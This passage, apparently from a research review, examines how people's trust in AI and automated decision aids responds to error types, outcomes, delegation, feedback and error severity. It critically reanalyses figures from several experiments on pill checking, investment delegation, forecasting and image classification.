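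Kim and colleagues give the difference in trust as 8.98 points in their text, but the averages in their table differ by only 6.2. The table is probably right, because its figures reproduce the reported test statistic, while a difference of 8.98 would roughly double it. Kim and colleagues analysed the 66 averages as if they came from 66 people, although 31 people supplied two each. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, calculated in the same way, runs from about 2 to 10 points.

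### Did the outcome cause the difference?

Kim and colleagues argue that the aid was wrong in both cases, but the final outcome was usually worse after an incorrect reassurance, so people penalised that error more. This would be outcome bias if the two errors were otherwise alike, but they also gave the user different advice. When Sarah's system mistakes Z for Y, it misidentifies the pills but is right that she should check the bottle. Likewise, when the aid in the experiment mistakenly recognised a third object, it was in effect advising the participant to click "I was wrong", which was the correct response, whereas an incorrect reassurance advised the wrong one. A participant who judged the aid only by its advice, ignoring the outcome, would still have lost more trust after an incorrect reassurance.

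Participants may also have missed many of the simple errors. To spot one, they had to rotate another shape in their heads and realise that the aid had recognised a different object from the one in the picture they had chosen. Some may have seen only that the aid had doubted a wrong answer, and counted this as a success. An incorrect reassurance was much easier to notice, because the feedback showed that the answer the aid had endorsed was wrong.

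The size of the 6.2-point gap in trust is another reason to doubt that outcomes explain it. Good outcomes were 38.5 percentage points more common after simple errors, so if trust depended only on the outcome, a good outcome would have to leave trust about 16 points higher than a bad one to produce the gap (6.2 ÷ 0.385). Trust would then have risen by about 5 points after errors that ended well and fallen by about 11 after errors that ended badly. In the memory test, a good outcome after wrong advice was associated with a difference of only 1.3 points. If the effect were the same size here, outcomes would account for about half a point of the 6.2. People may react more strongly in one task than in another, but probably not twelve times as strongly, so most of the gap probably came from the kind of error.

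A fairer test would compare good and bad outcomes after the same kind of error. *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction* gives no trust figures for this comparison, but according to the abstract on the publisher's website, for each of five patterns, trust fell more when the final answer was wrong. The patterns were the two errors above, a third error in which the aid misidentified a right first answer, and correct recognition of a right or a wrong first answer.

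This is potentially better evidence of outcome bias than the main comparison. After an incorrect reassurance, participants who ended with the right answer had rejected the aid's verdict, as had people in the memory test who overcame wrong advice. After a simple error, participants who ended with the right answer had heeded the aid's warning, and those who dismissed it ended up wrong. If trust fell further after bad outcomes in both cases, participants cannot simply have been punishing the aid for misleading them. Higher trust beforehand would not easily explain the pattern either, because people who dismiss a warning probably trust the aid less to begin with.

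However, the abstract gives neither the size of these differences nor a statistical test. Some of the comparisons must also rest on very few trials, since participants seldom rejected an incorrect reassurance and had at most about six chances to do so. In the memory test, the outcome had no clear effect when the advice was right, which is the case closest to a misidentification that leads to a useful warning.

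### Errors that prompt a second look

*Beyond Binary Decisions* (Kim, Lester and Yang, 2025) examines how these error types affect trust and performance. A consultancy's web summary of the paper, *Enterprise AI Analysis*, describes the same sequence of steps as the 2023 experiment. The paper may therefore be a fuller analysis of the same data, so counting it as independent confirmation would be unwise.

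Researchers often describe an aid's performance using signal detection theory, which divides the world into two states, such as a bottle containing the right drug or the wrong one. An aid can then err only by missing a problem or raising a false alarm. Kim and colleagues argue that this is too simple when there are more than two possible answers. Sarah's system can misidentify a pill and still be right to raise an alarm. With only two states, this error would be counted as a success.

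According to the summary, participants who started with a wrong answer did about as well after a simple error as when the aid recognised their choice correctly. Incorrect reassurance led to the worst performance, the greatest loss of trust and quicker mistakes. The summary is inconsistent about trust after simple errors, which rises in one place, though by less than after a correct recognition, and falls moderately in another. The average change in 2023 was close to zero (−0.8), so a small rise or a small fall would not be surprising.

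If performance really was about the same after simple errors and correct recognitions, a simple error worked much like correct advice. The lenient response to simple errors could then reflect outcome bias, but it could also reflect people sensibly valuing a warning they needed. If trust rose less after a simple error than after a correct recognition, the outcome can hardly explain the difference, because the outcomes were about equally good. At least some participants would then have noticed and cared that the aid got the object wrong.

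### Working pharmacists

The same research group also measured pharmacists' trust in an AI aid. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) asked 30 licensed American pharmacists to check pictures of 100 filled bottles using the aid. It made 18 errors, rejecting the right drug 16 times and approving the wrong drug twice. The pharmacists saw its advice before they decided, and they had not filled the bottles themselves, so a wrong approval gave them misleading advice but did not confirm a mistake they had already made.

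Trust fell more after a wrong approval than after a wrong rejection (*d* = 0.48). One pharmacist explained the leniency towards wrong rejections by saying that "AI should be there as a cautionary tool". Kim and colleagues suggest that trust may have fallen more after wrong approvals because a wrong drug can do harm. The study used pictures and no patient took any drug, so the pharmacists could have been responding to the harm such an error might cause in real life, which is a good reason to be wary of an aid even when nobody gets hurt. The analysis did not separate pharmacists who caught the wrong drug from those who accepted it, so it cannot show whether pharmacists forgave the errors they caught.

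The study's design makes this result less certain. Half the pharmacists also saw a chart of how certain the AI was, and the difference between the two errors was significant only in that group. The chart showed high certainty when the aid approved a wrong drug, so the pharmacists may have been reacting to the misplaced certainty. The trials also came in a fixed order with only two wrong approvals, so everyone was probably reacting to the same two bottles.

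Pharmacists make mistakes that an aid could confirm. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, a companion paper on performance, reports that pharmacists working without help rejected 81.2 per cent of the wrong drugs. When the AI correctly advised rejection, they rejected 91.8 per cent without the chart and 96.1 per cent with it.

In the group's experiment with 50 pharmacists, average trust fell more after the other error. When the advice appeared before the decision, as in the earlier study, trust fell by an average of 16.0 points after the AI rejected a right drug and 12.8 points after it approved a wrong one. Kim and colleagues did not test this difference, and their table appears to switch the numbers of observations for the two errors. Still, the result does not support the idea that pharmacists consistently lose more trust after the more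 dangerous error.

In the other part of that experiment, the AI responded only when it disagreed with the pharmacist. This is closer to Sarah's situation, because not responding to a mistake implied that the pharmacist was right. When the bottle held the wrong drug, trust in the AI fell slightly more after it failed to respond to a mistake than after it objected to a correct decision. This fits outcome bias, but the difference was not significant.

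When the bottle held the right drug, the AI lost less trust by staying silent about a pharmacist's mistaken rejection than by raising a false alarm. Kim and colleagues doubt that the consequences explain the difference, since following the false alarm would only have meant checking or refilling the bottle. They suggest that an AI's error stands out when it contradicts a pharmacist who is right, whereas pharmacists who have made the same mistake share the blame.

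Shared blame does not explain the students' reactions, because they lost the most trust when the aid endorsed their own mistake. The difference may arise because people react most strongly to advice that is both explicit and wrong. The students saw the aid explicitly confirm a wrong answer, while the error they were lenient about had given them a useful warning. The pharmacists saw an explicit false alarm in one case and nothing in the other. However, the results for wrong drugs do not fit this explanation.

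## Investment decisions delegated to an algorithm

The same decision to gamble can end well or badly, which was not true of the two kinds of error in the experiment with rotated shapes. Ismagilova and Ploner (2025), in *Ain't blaming you*, used a gamble to test whether people judge decisions by their results even when an algorithm has made them. They adapted the experiment from Tilburg in which principals paid lucky agents more, by letting the agent hand the decision to an algorithm.

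Ismagilova's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Human technology interaction*, contains the full design and results. The researchers recruited 901 people in the UK, 100 for a preliminary session and the rest as principals or agents in the main experiment. The agent could put none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the principal's money into the same risky asset as in Tilburg. The asset gained 250 per cent with a probability of one third and otherwise lost everything.

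The algorithm drew at random from the investments that human agents had chosen in the preliminary session, so its investments were on average as risky as theirs. About half the agents used it. Each principal could then raise or cut the agent's pay by up to 50 points. Half the principals did this before they knew the result, and the other half did it afterwards.

Principals who did not know the result gave an average of 20.6 points. Those who saw a success gave 11.8 more, and those who saw a failure gave 9.2 fewer. The table splits these averages by who chose the investment, using regression coefficients from the thesis.

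| Who chose the investment | Result unknown | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 22.0 | 33.5 | 13.8 |
| The algorithm | 19.3 | 31.4 | 9.0 |

The gap between success and failure was 19.7 points for agents who made the choice themselves and 22.4 points for those who delegated it, a difference that was not significant. Ismagilova had expected more outcome bias towards the agents who did not delegate, since they were more responsible for the choice.

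We can be fairly confident that outcome bias persisted when the algorithm chose, but not that the two gaps are equal. The investment usually failed, so only about 54 principals saw a success, and they were split between the two kinds of agent. Based on the standard errors in the thesis, the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points smaller to 18 points larger when the algorithm chose.

Ismagilova also suggests that agents who take large risks do better to use the algorithm, because principals punished failure more as the stakes rose only when the agent had made the choice. The evidence is very thin. When all the money was lost, principals took an average of 17.5 points from agents who had chosen for themselves and gave 13.3 to those who had delegated. The standard errors imply that these averages come from four and six agents, respectively. When the agent or algorithm had risked and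 lost three quarters of the money, the pattern reversed, with agents who had chosen for themselves receiving 10 points and those who had delegated losing 13.

### What the rewards say about the algorithm

The principals rewarded or punished the human agent, even when the algorithm had picked the investment. A principal who gave less after a failure may have thought less of the algorithm, or of the agent for using it, or may have been annoyed at losing money. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about trust in the algorithm. The algorithm also made the decision instead of giving advice. A losing investment was not an error, because the risk was worth taking on average.

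A survey at the end came closer to measuring trust by asking principals whether algorithms generally make better investment decisions than humans. Opinions were evenly balanced among principals who had seen a success and more favourable to algorithms among those who had seen a failure, but Ismagilova reports no statistical test of this difference. After failures, principals also tended to agree that they would have given more if the agent had made the other choice about delegating. They did so whether or not the agent had used the algorithm, which suggests they wished for a different result and had no settled view about who should invest.

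The agents did not seem to expect algorithms to protect them from blame. They delegated about as often when principals would know the result (50 per cent) as when principals would not (52 per cent).

### Delegating work that affects someone else

An earlier experiment suggested that machines do offer some protection. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) gave 149 people at a German university ten visual logic puzzles. Participants then decided whether another person's payment should depend on their own answers or on a delegate's. The delegate was another participant for 76 of them, and for the other 73 it was an algorithm programmed to perform as well as the people in the room. The other person received extra money if one answer, drawn at random from the ten, was right.

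Everyone also said how much they would add to or take from the pay of the participant whose decision affected them, up to 40 units, or €4. They gave an amount for each of four possibilities before learning which had happened. The table shows the averages.

| Whose answers counted | Right answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own (human delegate available) | 20.3 | 7.3 | 13.0 |
| Human delegate's | 20.9 | 8.3 | 12.7 |
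| Own (machine delegate available) | 23.8 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Machine delegate's | 27.0 | 13.0 | 14.0 |

When someone's own answer was wrong, others could reasonably suspect that they were bad at the puzzles and should have delegated. But all the participants had seen how well their group's potential delegates performed, so a delegate's wrong answer revealed nothing new about the person who had delegated. People still gave that person much less after a wrong answer, and the reduction was about as large with a machine delegate as with a human one. In this respect, the result agrees with Ismagilova and Ploner's.

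Feier and colleagues instead emphasise the comparison between people who delegated and people who relied on themselves. After a wrong answer, those who had delegated to the machine received 4.4 units more (*p* = .041), while those who had delegated to a human received only 1.0 unit more, which was not significant. After right answers, neither kind of delegation made a significant difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment for bad outcomes by delegating to machines but not by delegating to humans.

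This conclusion needs a direct comparison between the two groups, which the paper does not report. In a rough comparison based on the reported averages and standard deviations, people who had delegated to a machine received 4.7 units more after a wrong answer than those who had delegated to a human, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −3 to 12. It is also doubtful that the advantage appears only after bad outcomes, because people who had delegated to the machine received 3.2 units more than those who had relied on themselves after a right answer, not much less than the 4.4 after a wrong one.

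People may also resent delegation to a machine. In *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), borrowers were less likely to repay a loan when the lender had delegated the lending decision, and less likely still when the lender had delegated it to an algorithm. The borrowers explained that the lender had made little effort and was not really involved. Both this result and the puzzle result could be right, because the borrowers had received a favour and the puzzle participants had suffered a loss. Using an algorithm may reduce both the gratitude a lender earns and the blame someone receives when the algorithm fails.

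### Decisions about patients and employees

In *Medical AI and human dignity*, Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022) directly asked 478 North American participants how much they trusted a human or AI decision maker. Each participant imagined being the patient in two or three short scenarios, in which a healthcare professional or an AI app either diagnosed a condition or decided who would get a kidney or a ventilator. Formosa and colleagues counted getting the kidney or ventilator as a good outcome, and also receiving a diagnosis, because it explained the patient's symptoms. The table gives average trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

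| Decision | Decision maker | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney or ventilator | Human | 3.63 | 3.23 |
| Kidney or ventilator | AI | 3.14 | 2.70 |
| Diagnosis | Human | 3.69 | 3.55 |
| Diagnosis | AI | 3.23 | 2.93 |

People trusted the AI less than the human in every case. For kidneys and ventilators, a bad outcome was associated with a similar loss of trust in the human (0.40 points) and the AI (0.44). For diagnoses, the loss was 0.30 points for the AI and a statistically insignificant 0.14 for the human. The difference between those two losses is well within the range of chance, so it is not good evidence that people judge AI more by results.

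Formosa and colleagues call the preference for good outcomes an outcome bias, but it differs somewhat from the one Baron and Hershey studied. In the bypass case, the surgeon made the same decision whether the patient lived or died, whereas here the outcome was the decision itself. A patient who is refused a kidney may reasonably wonder whether the decision maker weighed the evidence properly, and the short scenarios gave little information for checking this. Some participants clearly judged by results, such as one who felt respected "because I got a good result". Others took the absence of a diagnosis as good news, which may have made the gap for diagnoses smaller.

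Formosa and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on personnel decisions such as hiring and firing, in which people felt they were treated with more dignity when the decision went their way, whether a manager or an AI made it. The same caution applies, because hired and rejected applicants received different decisions rather than the same decision with different luck.

### Algorithm aversion

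If people are harder on machines than on humans, they might forgive an aid's harmless errors less readily than a person's. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, trace this idea to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people preferred human forecasters to more accurate algorithms, particularly after seeing the algorithms make mistakes. One explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so a single mistake disappoints them more.

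Outcome bias is how much people's reaction to an error depends on its result, so it can be the same for humans and machines even if people react more strongly to a machine's errors, as in algorithm aversion. For example, someone might lose twice as much trust in a machine as in a person after every error, but halve that loss for both when the error does no harm. The forecasting studies cannot show whether outcome bias differs between humans and machines, because a forecast is wrong precisely when the result differs from it. Researchers would need both to make the same errors, some harmful and some harmless.

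Later research suggests that algorithm aversion is less general than it seemed in 2015. People sometimes prefer algorithms, especially for tasks that seem objective. In *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues found that clients would rather delegate investments to an algorithm than to a finance professional. In experiments on loan applications, X-ray images and chemical containers, people trusted a human expert more than an AI, but one obvious mistake did not damage their trust in the AI more than their trust in the human.

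People can also distrust a machine without blaming it much. Feier and colleagues cite evidence that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates by race or gender than when a person does. Someone who thinks a machine has no intentions may not blame it for a mistake but may still expect it to repeat it. Low blame is therefore weak evidence that people have forgiven a machine enough to rely on it again.

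### An AI that corrects a human expert

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied harmless errors by a human adviser. Their 157 participants played students who needed a timetable for the next semester. In some versions, the adviser failed to notice that the student had picked an invalid course. The adviser then corrected the mistake alone, asked an AI to check the timetable, or was interrupted by an AI monitoring the conversation. Every student ended up with a valid timetable.

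Students who saw a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use it again, although the mistake had done them no harm. People in the memory test also lost trust in the aid after harmless errors. But no student ended up with a bad timetable, so the experiment cannot show whether the good outcome weakened their reaction.

Trust in the AI that caught the mistake did not rise significantly. In the memory test, by contrast, people's trust rose most when the aid saved them from their own wrong answer. The students may have given the AI less credit because it corrected someone else, or because they saw the adviser as responsible for the whole service. The adviser seemed to lose less trust when an AI was involved, and least when the AI stepped in automatically, but these differences were not significant either.

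### Runs of success and failure

People often know how an adviser's past predictions turned out without knowing how the adviser made them. Herold and colleagues tested how 900 people use such a record. Each participant saw 24 sequences of eight successes and failures, and decided after each one whether to count on the next outcome being a success. All three groups of participants saw the same sequences, but one group believed they came from an AI's stock-market predictions, another from a human forecaster's, and the third from dice rolls.

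The researchers compared each sequence with one in which successes and failures were swapped, so a record with six successes had a counterpart with two. A better record raised people's expectations most for the human forecaster, less for the AI and least for the dice. Participants thus treated the AI's record as evidence of ability, but as weaker evidence than the same record from a person.

Judging by results can be sensible here, as with Baron and Hershey's deck of unknown make-up. The smaller reaction to the AI's record does not support the idea that people are especially quick to turn against a machine that fails. But it does not rule the idea out, because each comparison swapped successes for failures, and a weak reaction to the AI's successes could hide a strong reaction to its failures.

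People also reacted to recent streaks by the AI and the human in much the same way. With the dice, they were much more inclined to expect a streak to reverse, as gamblers do when they think a number is due.

The last part of the experiment was closer to a test of outcome bias. Most of the sequences had come up more than once, sometimes before a success and sometimes before a failure. Herold and colleagues could therefore use real outcomes to tell some participants that they had judged well and others that they had judged badly, largely regardless of how sensibly they had chosen. Participants then picked an AI or a human as the source of one final sequence. Negative feedback did not put them off the AI significantly more than it put them off the human. However, the feedback was about participants' own judgements, so those told they had done badly could blame themselves as easily as the forecaster.

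## Feedback on results and the size of the harm

People can judge an aid by its results only if they see them. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* reports two experiments that tested how feedback affects reliance by showing results to some people but not others.

### Predicting second dates

The 1,511 participants, recruited online, read about couples from speed-dating events and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They saw each couple's ages and races, how the two had rated each other on qualities such as sincerity and attractiveness, and how well their interests matched. After judging 12 couples alone, two of them for practice, they judged the same couples again with predictions from an AI that was right about 79 per cent of the time. Three of the six groups also learned, after each revised estimate, whether the couple had gone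 on a second date. Participants earned up to $5, with more for better estimates.

The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − AI's estimate)

Someone who starts at 40 per cent, sees the AI's estimate of 80 and settles on 60 has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 1 means adopting the AI's estimate, a weight above 1 means going past it, and a negative weight means moving away from it. The researchers call this behavioural trust, but this report calls it reliance because participants didn't have to say how they felt about the AI.

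Seeing results raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Charts explaining the AI's predictions had a smaller and less consistent effect. But feedback improved people's accuracy only slightly, and the improvement was not significant in the second experiment. One reason may be that feedback made their responses more extreme. They went past the AI's estimate in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent without feedback, and moved away from it in 7 per cent, compared with 3 per cent.

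Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people judge each other by intentions and machines by outcomes, and the researchers cite this idea to explain why results mattered more than explanations. The experiment with delegated investments gives little support to the idea, because results changed people's rewards about as much when a human had made the choice as when an algorithm had.

### When following the AI backfires

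In an exploratory analysis, the researchers looked at what happened after the AI's prediction turned out worse than the user's own first estimate. If the user had moved towards the AI, its advice had done harm. On the next trial, people who saw results relied less on the AI and made less accurate estimates. The AI was usually better than its users, so relying on it less tended to reduce their accuracy.

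People who did not see results also followed harmful advice, but these errors were masked, and their reliance did not fall. This suggests that people who saw results were reacting to them. Part of the loss of accuracy may have another cause, because a similar pattern appeared without feedback, though it was a bit less than a third of the size and just short of significance (*p* = .053).

The statistic behind the drop in reliance is also ambiguous. It shows that the link between following the AI on one trial and following it on the next was weaker when the AI had done worse than the user. That could be because people followed the AI less after it harmed their results, more after it helped, or both.

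None of this tests outcome bias, because the AI's error differed between the good and bad cases. The couple's decision determined both how wrong the AI was and how well the user did. The harm also depended on how closely the user followed the advice, which was also a problem in the memory test.

The AI's predictions were probabilities, so a single result is weak evidence against them. If an AI correctly gives each of ten couples a 70 per cent chance of meeting again, about three couples will not. A user who largely gives up on the AI after one of those three is judging a gamble by its result, much as Baron and Hershey's students did. However, the participants had to learn how good the AI was as they went along, so some adjustment after each result was reasonable.

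### Severe and minor mistakes

Bad outcomes also vary in severity. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to check an AI's labels on 14 images. Some played a military operator looking for threats, and others a social media moderator protecting teenagers. The AI either made no mistakes or wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. In an earlier survey, 117 other people judged which of these mistakes would be severe.

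After the last image, participants filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire. The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Group | Error first | Error last | Error at a random point | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe error | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Minor error | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.26 |

Nobody in the two groups in the last column saw an error, so the groups differ only in their labels. The 0.14 gap between them is a rough idea of how much the averages vary by chance. Compared with no error, a minor error barely changed trust, whereas a severe one lowered it by roughly 0.4 points.

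Trust was lowest when the severe error came last. Those participants answered the questionnaire right after the error, while those who saw the error first then watched the AI get 13 images right before answering. When Freel and colleagues excluded the groups with no error, severity and timing each still had a significant effect, but the evidence that they reinforced each other weakened (*p* = .08).

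Freel and colleagues conclude that people were less forgiving in the military role, where a severe final error left trust 0.91 points lower than a minor one. They found no significant differences in the moderator role. But the pattern did not differ significantly between the two roles when tested directly (*p* = .58), so the role may not have mattered.

The severe and minor errors were different mistakes on different images, so a severe error may have looked more stupid as well as more dangerous. One participant complained both that the error could have led to deaths and that "a human would not have made that mistake". The feedback may also have influenced the ratings. On a sample screen from the study, the correction ends by calling the mistake "very minor", and participants who read something like this could have just accepted the researchers' judgement.

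Nobody came to any harm in the experiment, so participants were responding to what such an error might do. This can be a good reason to trust an aid less:

expected loss per recommendation = chance of an error × average loss from an error

If an aid is wrong once in 100 recommendations and each error costs $1,000, its user loses an average of $10 per recommendation. If another is wrong once in ten but each error costs $10, its user loses only $1, so the more accurate aid is worse to follow. A user who learns that an aid makes expensive kinds of mistakes should therefore trust it less. But if the user already knew what such mistakes usually cost, trusting the aid less because one happened to cost more would be outcome bias.

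*Evaluating the Effects of Consequences of Error on Trust in AI-Aided Task* (2025), an eye-tracking study with 35 participants, is about the same question. It would test outcome bias only if the AI made the same error with mild consequences in some trials and serious ones in others. Even if every participant experienced both, a sample of 35 could reliably detect only an effect of about half a standard deviation or more, and the effect in the memory test was smaller (0.36). Eye tracking could still help by showing whether people overlooked the harmless errors, as some may have done in the memory test.

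### Snow forecasts and school closures

A weather forecast can be wrong without leading to a wrong decision. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) told students to close a school if at least six inches of snow would fall. If the forecast is three inches and five fall, the forecast is off by two inches, but the school rightly stays open. If the forecast is four inches and six fall, the error is the same size, but the school stays open when it should have closed.

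This arrangement could fill a gap left by the memory test, where nobody could follow wrong advice and still succeed. Here, a student can rely on an inaccurate forecast and still make the right decision. But all the harmless misses in the experiment were one inch and all the harmful ones were two, so the harmful forecasts were also less accurate. Short did not set out to compare trust after the two kinds of miss.

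Making every forecast wrong by two inches would solve this problem. A forecast of nine inches when seven fall is as inaccurate as a forecast of seven when five fall, but only the forecast of seven closes a school needlessly. The result would still be open to argument, because a forecaster who is two inches off but correctly predicts whether snowfall will reach the level for closing the school has, in effect, given the right advice.

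Short counted a forecast as an error only if it pointed to the wrong decision. In one set of ten forecasts, five gave the wrong amount of snow, but the forecaster counted as 70 per cent reliable because only three of those were on the wrong side of six inches. Feedback after each trial followed the same rule and showed students whether the forecast had matched the correct decision. Students who followed this feedback would have had little reason to blame the forecaster for misses that did not change the decision.

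Students seemed to understand that a small error matters more near the six-inch line. When a forecast was further from the line, they trusted it slightly more and followed it much more often. Distance from the line explained only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in trust, but 31 per cent of the variation in whether students followed the forecast in one experiment and 42 per cent in the other. Students made these judgements before they knew how much snow had fallen, so this is not outcome bias. But it shows that the possible consequences of an error can change what people do while hardly changing how much they say they trust the aid.

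### Bad luck or bad arithmetic?

Short ran the task twice to find out whether people react differently to errors caused by unpredictable weather than to errors caused by miscalculation. Each student saw one set of ten forecasts with some of the underlying data, such as temperature and humidity, and another set without it. In the first experiment, which had 208 students, the data matched the forecast even when the forecast was wrong, as if the weather had changed unexpectedly. In the second, which had 163, the data matched the snow that eventually fell, so a careful student could spot that the forecaster had miscalculated.

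Students' overall trust at the end of each set was lower in the second experiment (*p* = .04), as one would expect if people are more forgiving of bad luck. But their trust on individual trials and how often they followed the forecasts (*p* = .33) did not differ significantly between the experiments.

Even the difference in overall trust may be unrelated to miscalculation. It tended to come from the forecasts without data, which were the same in both experiments. Students in the second experiment may have rated these lower because the forecaster that showed its data looked better by comparison (a contrast effect). The two experiments also used separate groups of students, who may have differed in other ways.

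In the second experiment, showing the data raised overall trust but made students less likely to follow the forecasts. Perhaps they valued being able to check the forecaster and sometimes overruled it as a result. But their decisions were no more accurate, and several students found the data confusing. If many could not tell a miscalculation from bad luck, the comparison is weak evidence of whether they would have forgiven one more readily than the other.

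### How often an aid fails

Students followed forecasters with 90 per cent accuracy in about 90 per cent of trials, and those with 70 per cent accuracy in more than 80 per cent. Short regards the second figure as too high. But calibrated trust is not the same as following a forecaster only as often as it is right. Someone with no better information should always follow a forecaster that is right 70 per cent of the time, because following it on a random 70 per cent of trials and doing the opposite on the rest would give the right decision only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

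When the AI diagram tool that Anthis and colleagues tested made more errors, people's bids for it fell much less than its value did. At 50 cents per success, a tool that fails one time in ten is worth 45 cents per attempt, and one that fails half the time is worth 25. The value falls by 20 cents, but average bids fell by only 6, from 27 cents to 21. People therefore bid much too little for the good tool and only slightly too little for the poor one. They may have bid low because they had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves and might have expected to do worse than the demonstration.

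Anthis and colleagues also expected several errors to widen the small gap in bids between failures on simple and complex diagrams, but the gap was about two cents after one error and one cent after three or five. They suggest that people may accept an AI with unusual weaknesses as long as they can learn what the weaknesses are. Both patterns of failure followed the complexity of the diagram, so they may have been equally easy to learn.

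A failure in the demonstration did not harm participants and could even benefit them, because they earned 10 cents for each correct guess about whether the tool would succeed. However, comparing the failures they predicted with the ones they didn't would be a poor test of outcome bias, since people who predict a failure presumably already trust the tool less.

The number of errors alone does not predict how much people will trust an aid. Freel and colleagues' participants each saw one error, either severe or minor, and only the severe one clearly reduced their trust. Anthis and colleagues changed how often the tool failed while keeping the reward for success the same, and people relied on it less as failures became more common. Both reactions are sensible in principle, because the expected loss depends on how often an aid fails and how much harm each failure does. Neither experiment randomly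 varied how much harm the same error did, so neither can show whether people also blame an aid for bad luck.

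## Reliance on advisers whose errors stay hidden

In most of the experiments so far, participants could find out whether the aid had been right. People who use an aid at work often learn only how the task ended, and that is a poor measure of the aid. Suppose an aid is right with probability *r*, and its user follows all its right advice and catches a share *c* of its errors. If every caught error leads to a good result and every other error leads to a bad one, then:

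probability of a good result = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *c*

If an aid is right 70 per cent of the time and its user catches 80 per cent of its errors, the final result is good 94 per cent of the time (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8). The table compares this with three other combinations.

| How often the aid is right | Share of errors the user catches | Good results |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 40% | 94% |
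| 94% | none | 94% |
| 70% | 40% | 82% |

The first three users get the same results from very different aids. If they look only at results, they cannot tell how much of their success came from the aid and how much from their own checking.

The first user may well decide that checking is a waste of effort. If the user then catches only 40 per cent of the errors, good results fall to 82 per cent (last row) and bad results triple from 6 to 18 in every 100 tasks. Manzey and colleagues described this feedback loop, in which people who skip checks without harm then skip more.

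Bad results can correct the loop if the user sees them soon and connects them with the aid's advice, but this may take a while. A user whose tasks end well 82 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of five good results in a row, which could encourage even less checking.

The correction is much weaker if the errors that slip through seldom come to light. Suppose users learn of only one in ten of the errors they miss. Over 100 tasks, an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time makes 30 errors. A careful user catches 24 and learns of perhaps one more, so the aid seems to be right about 75 per cent of the time. A less careful user catches only 12 and learns of about two more, so the aid seems to be right about 86 per cent of the time. The less careful user ends up with a higher opinion of the aid, which is reasonable given the errors that user knows about.

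### Forgiving an error and missing it

The average trust adjustments in the memory test roughly indicate how much trust a user keeps in an aid when they forgive its errors, and how much when they never notice them. For example, a user might always pick the right picture first, with an aid that makes 8 errors in 40 trials.

| What happens with the eight errors | Calculation | Total change in trust |
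|---|---|---|
| The user notices them and none does harm | 32 × 1.2 − 8 × 3.7 | +8.8 |
| All of them do harm | 32 × 1.2 − 8 × 5.0 | −1.6 |
| The user notices none and counts each as a success | 40 × 1.2 | +48 |

Users partly forgive harmless errors, so a user ends up with 10.4 more points of trust when none of the eight errors does harm than when all of them do. If the user also notices none of the harmless errors, trust is another 39.2 points higher. Failing to notice just two of them would raise trust by 9.8 points, almost as much as partly forgiving all eight.

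These totals are only an illustration. Someone who starts at 60 cannot gain 48 points on a scale that stops at 100, and Yang and colleagues note that an average person's trust levels off with repeated use of the same aid. A user who misses an error may also not react to it at all. The last total would then be 38.4, still far above the other two.

### How well people notice errors

People's estimates of an aid's reliability may rise and fall with its true reliability (sensitivity) without matching it (calibration). *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines both, varying how much exposure people have to a decision aid and how noticeable its errors are.

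Someone who misses half of every aid's errors would think a 70 per cent reliable aid was 85 per cent reliable, and a 90 per cent reliable aid 95 per cent reliable. They would overrate both but still prefer the better one. They may prefer the worse one if its errors are harder to spot. If an aid is wrong 30 per cent of the time but two thirds of its errors go unnoticed, it would seem 90 per cent reliable, and so look better than an aid that is wrong 20 per cent of the time in obvious ways.

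An aid can also get worse without warning. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, estimated how large a decline has to be before people report it. Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was right 75 or 90 per cent of the time during training. Its reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. Over the next 100 trials, participants checked each output and pressed a button if they thought the aid had got worse.

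After 40 trials, a fall of about 10 percentage points was enough for half of the participants to have reported a decline. After 100 trials, the fall needed was 4.6 points for the aid that started at 90 per cent and 2.5 points for the one that started at 75 per cent.

People were readier to report a decline in the poorer aid whether or not it had declined, so this finding does not mean that they monitor a poor aid better. The coefficients Tan and colleagues report imply that, when nothing had changed, a typical participant had about a 31 per cent chance of reporting a decline in the poorer aid by the end, compared with 9 per cent for the better one. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good early record leads people to dismiss the first extra errors as chance.

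The participants were also looking for a decline and checking every output. Someone who relies on an aid to save time does neither, and would probably take longer to notice one.

### How often people follow wrong advice

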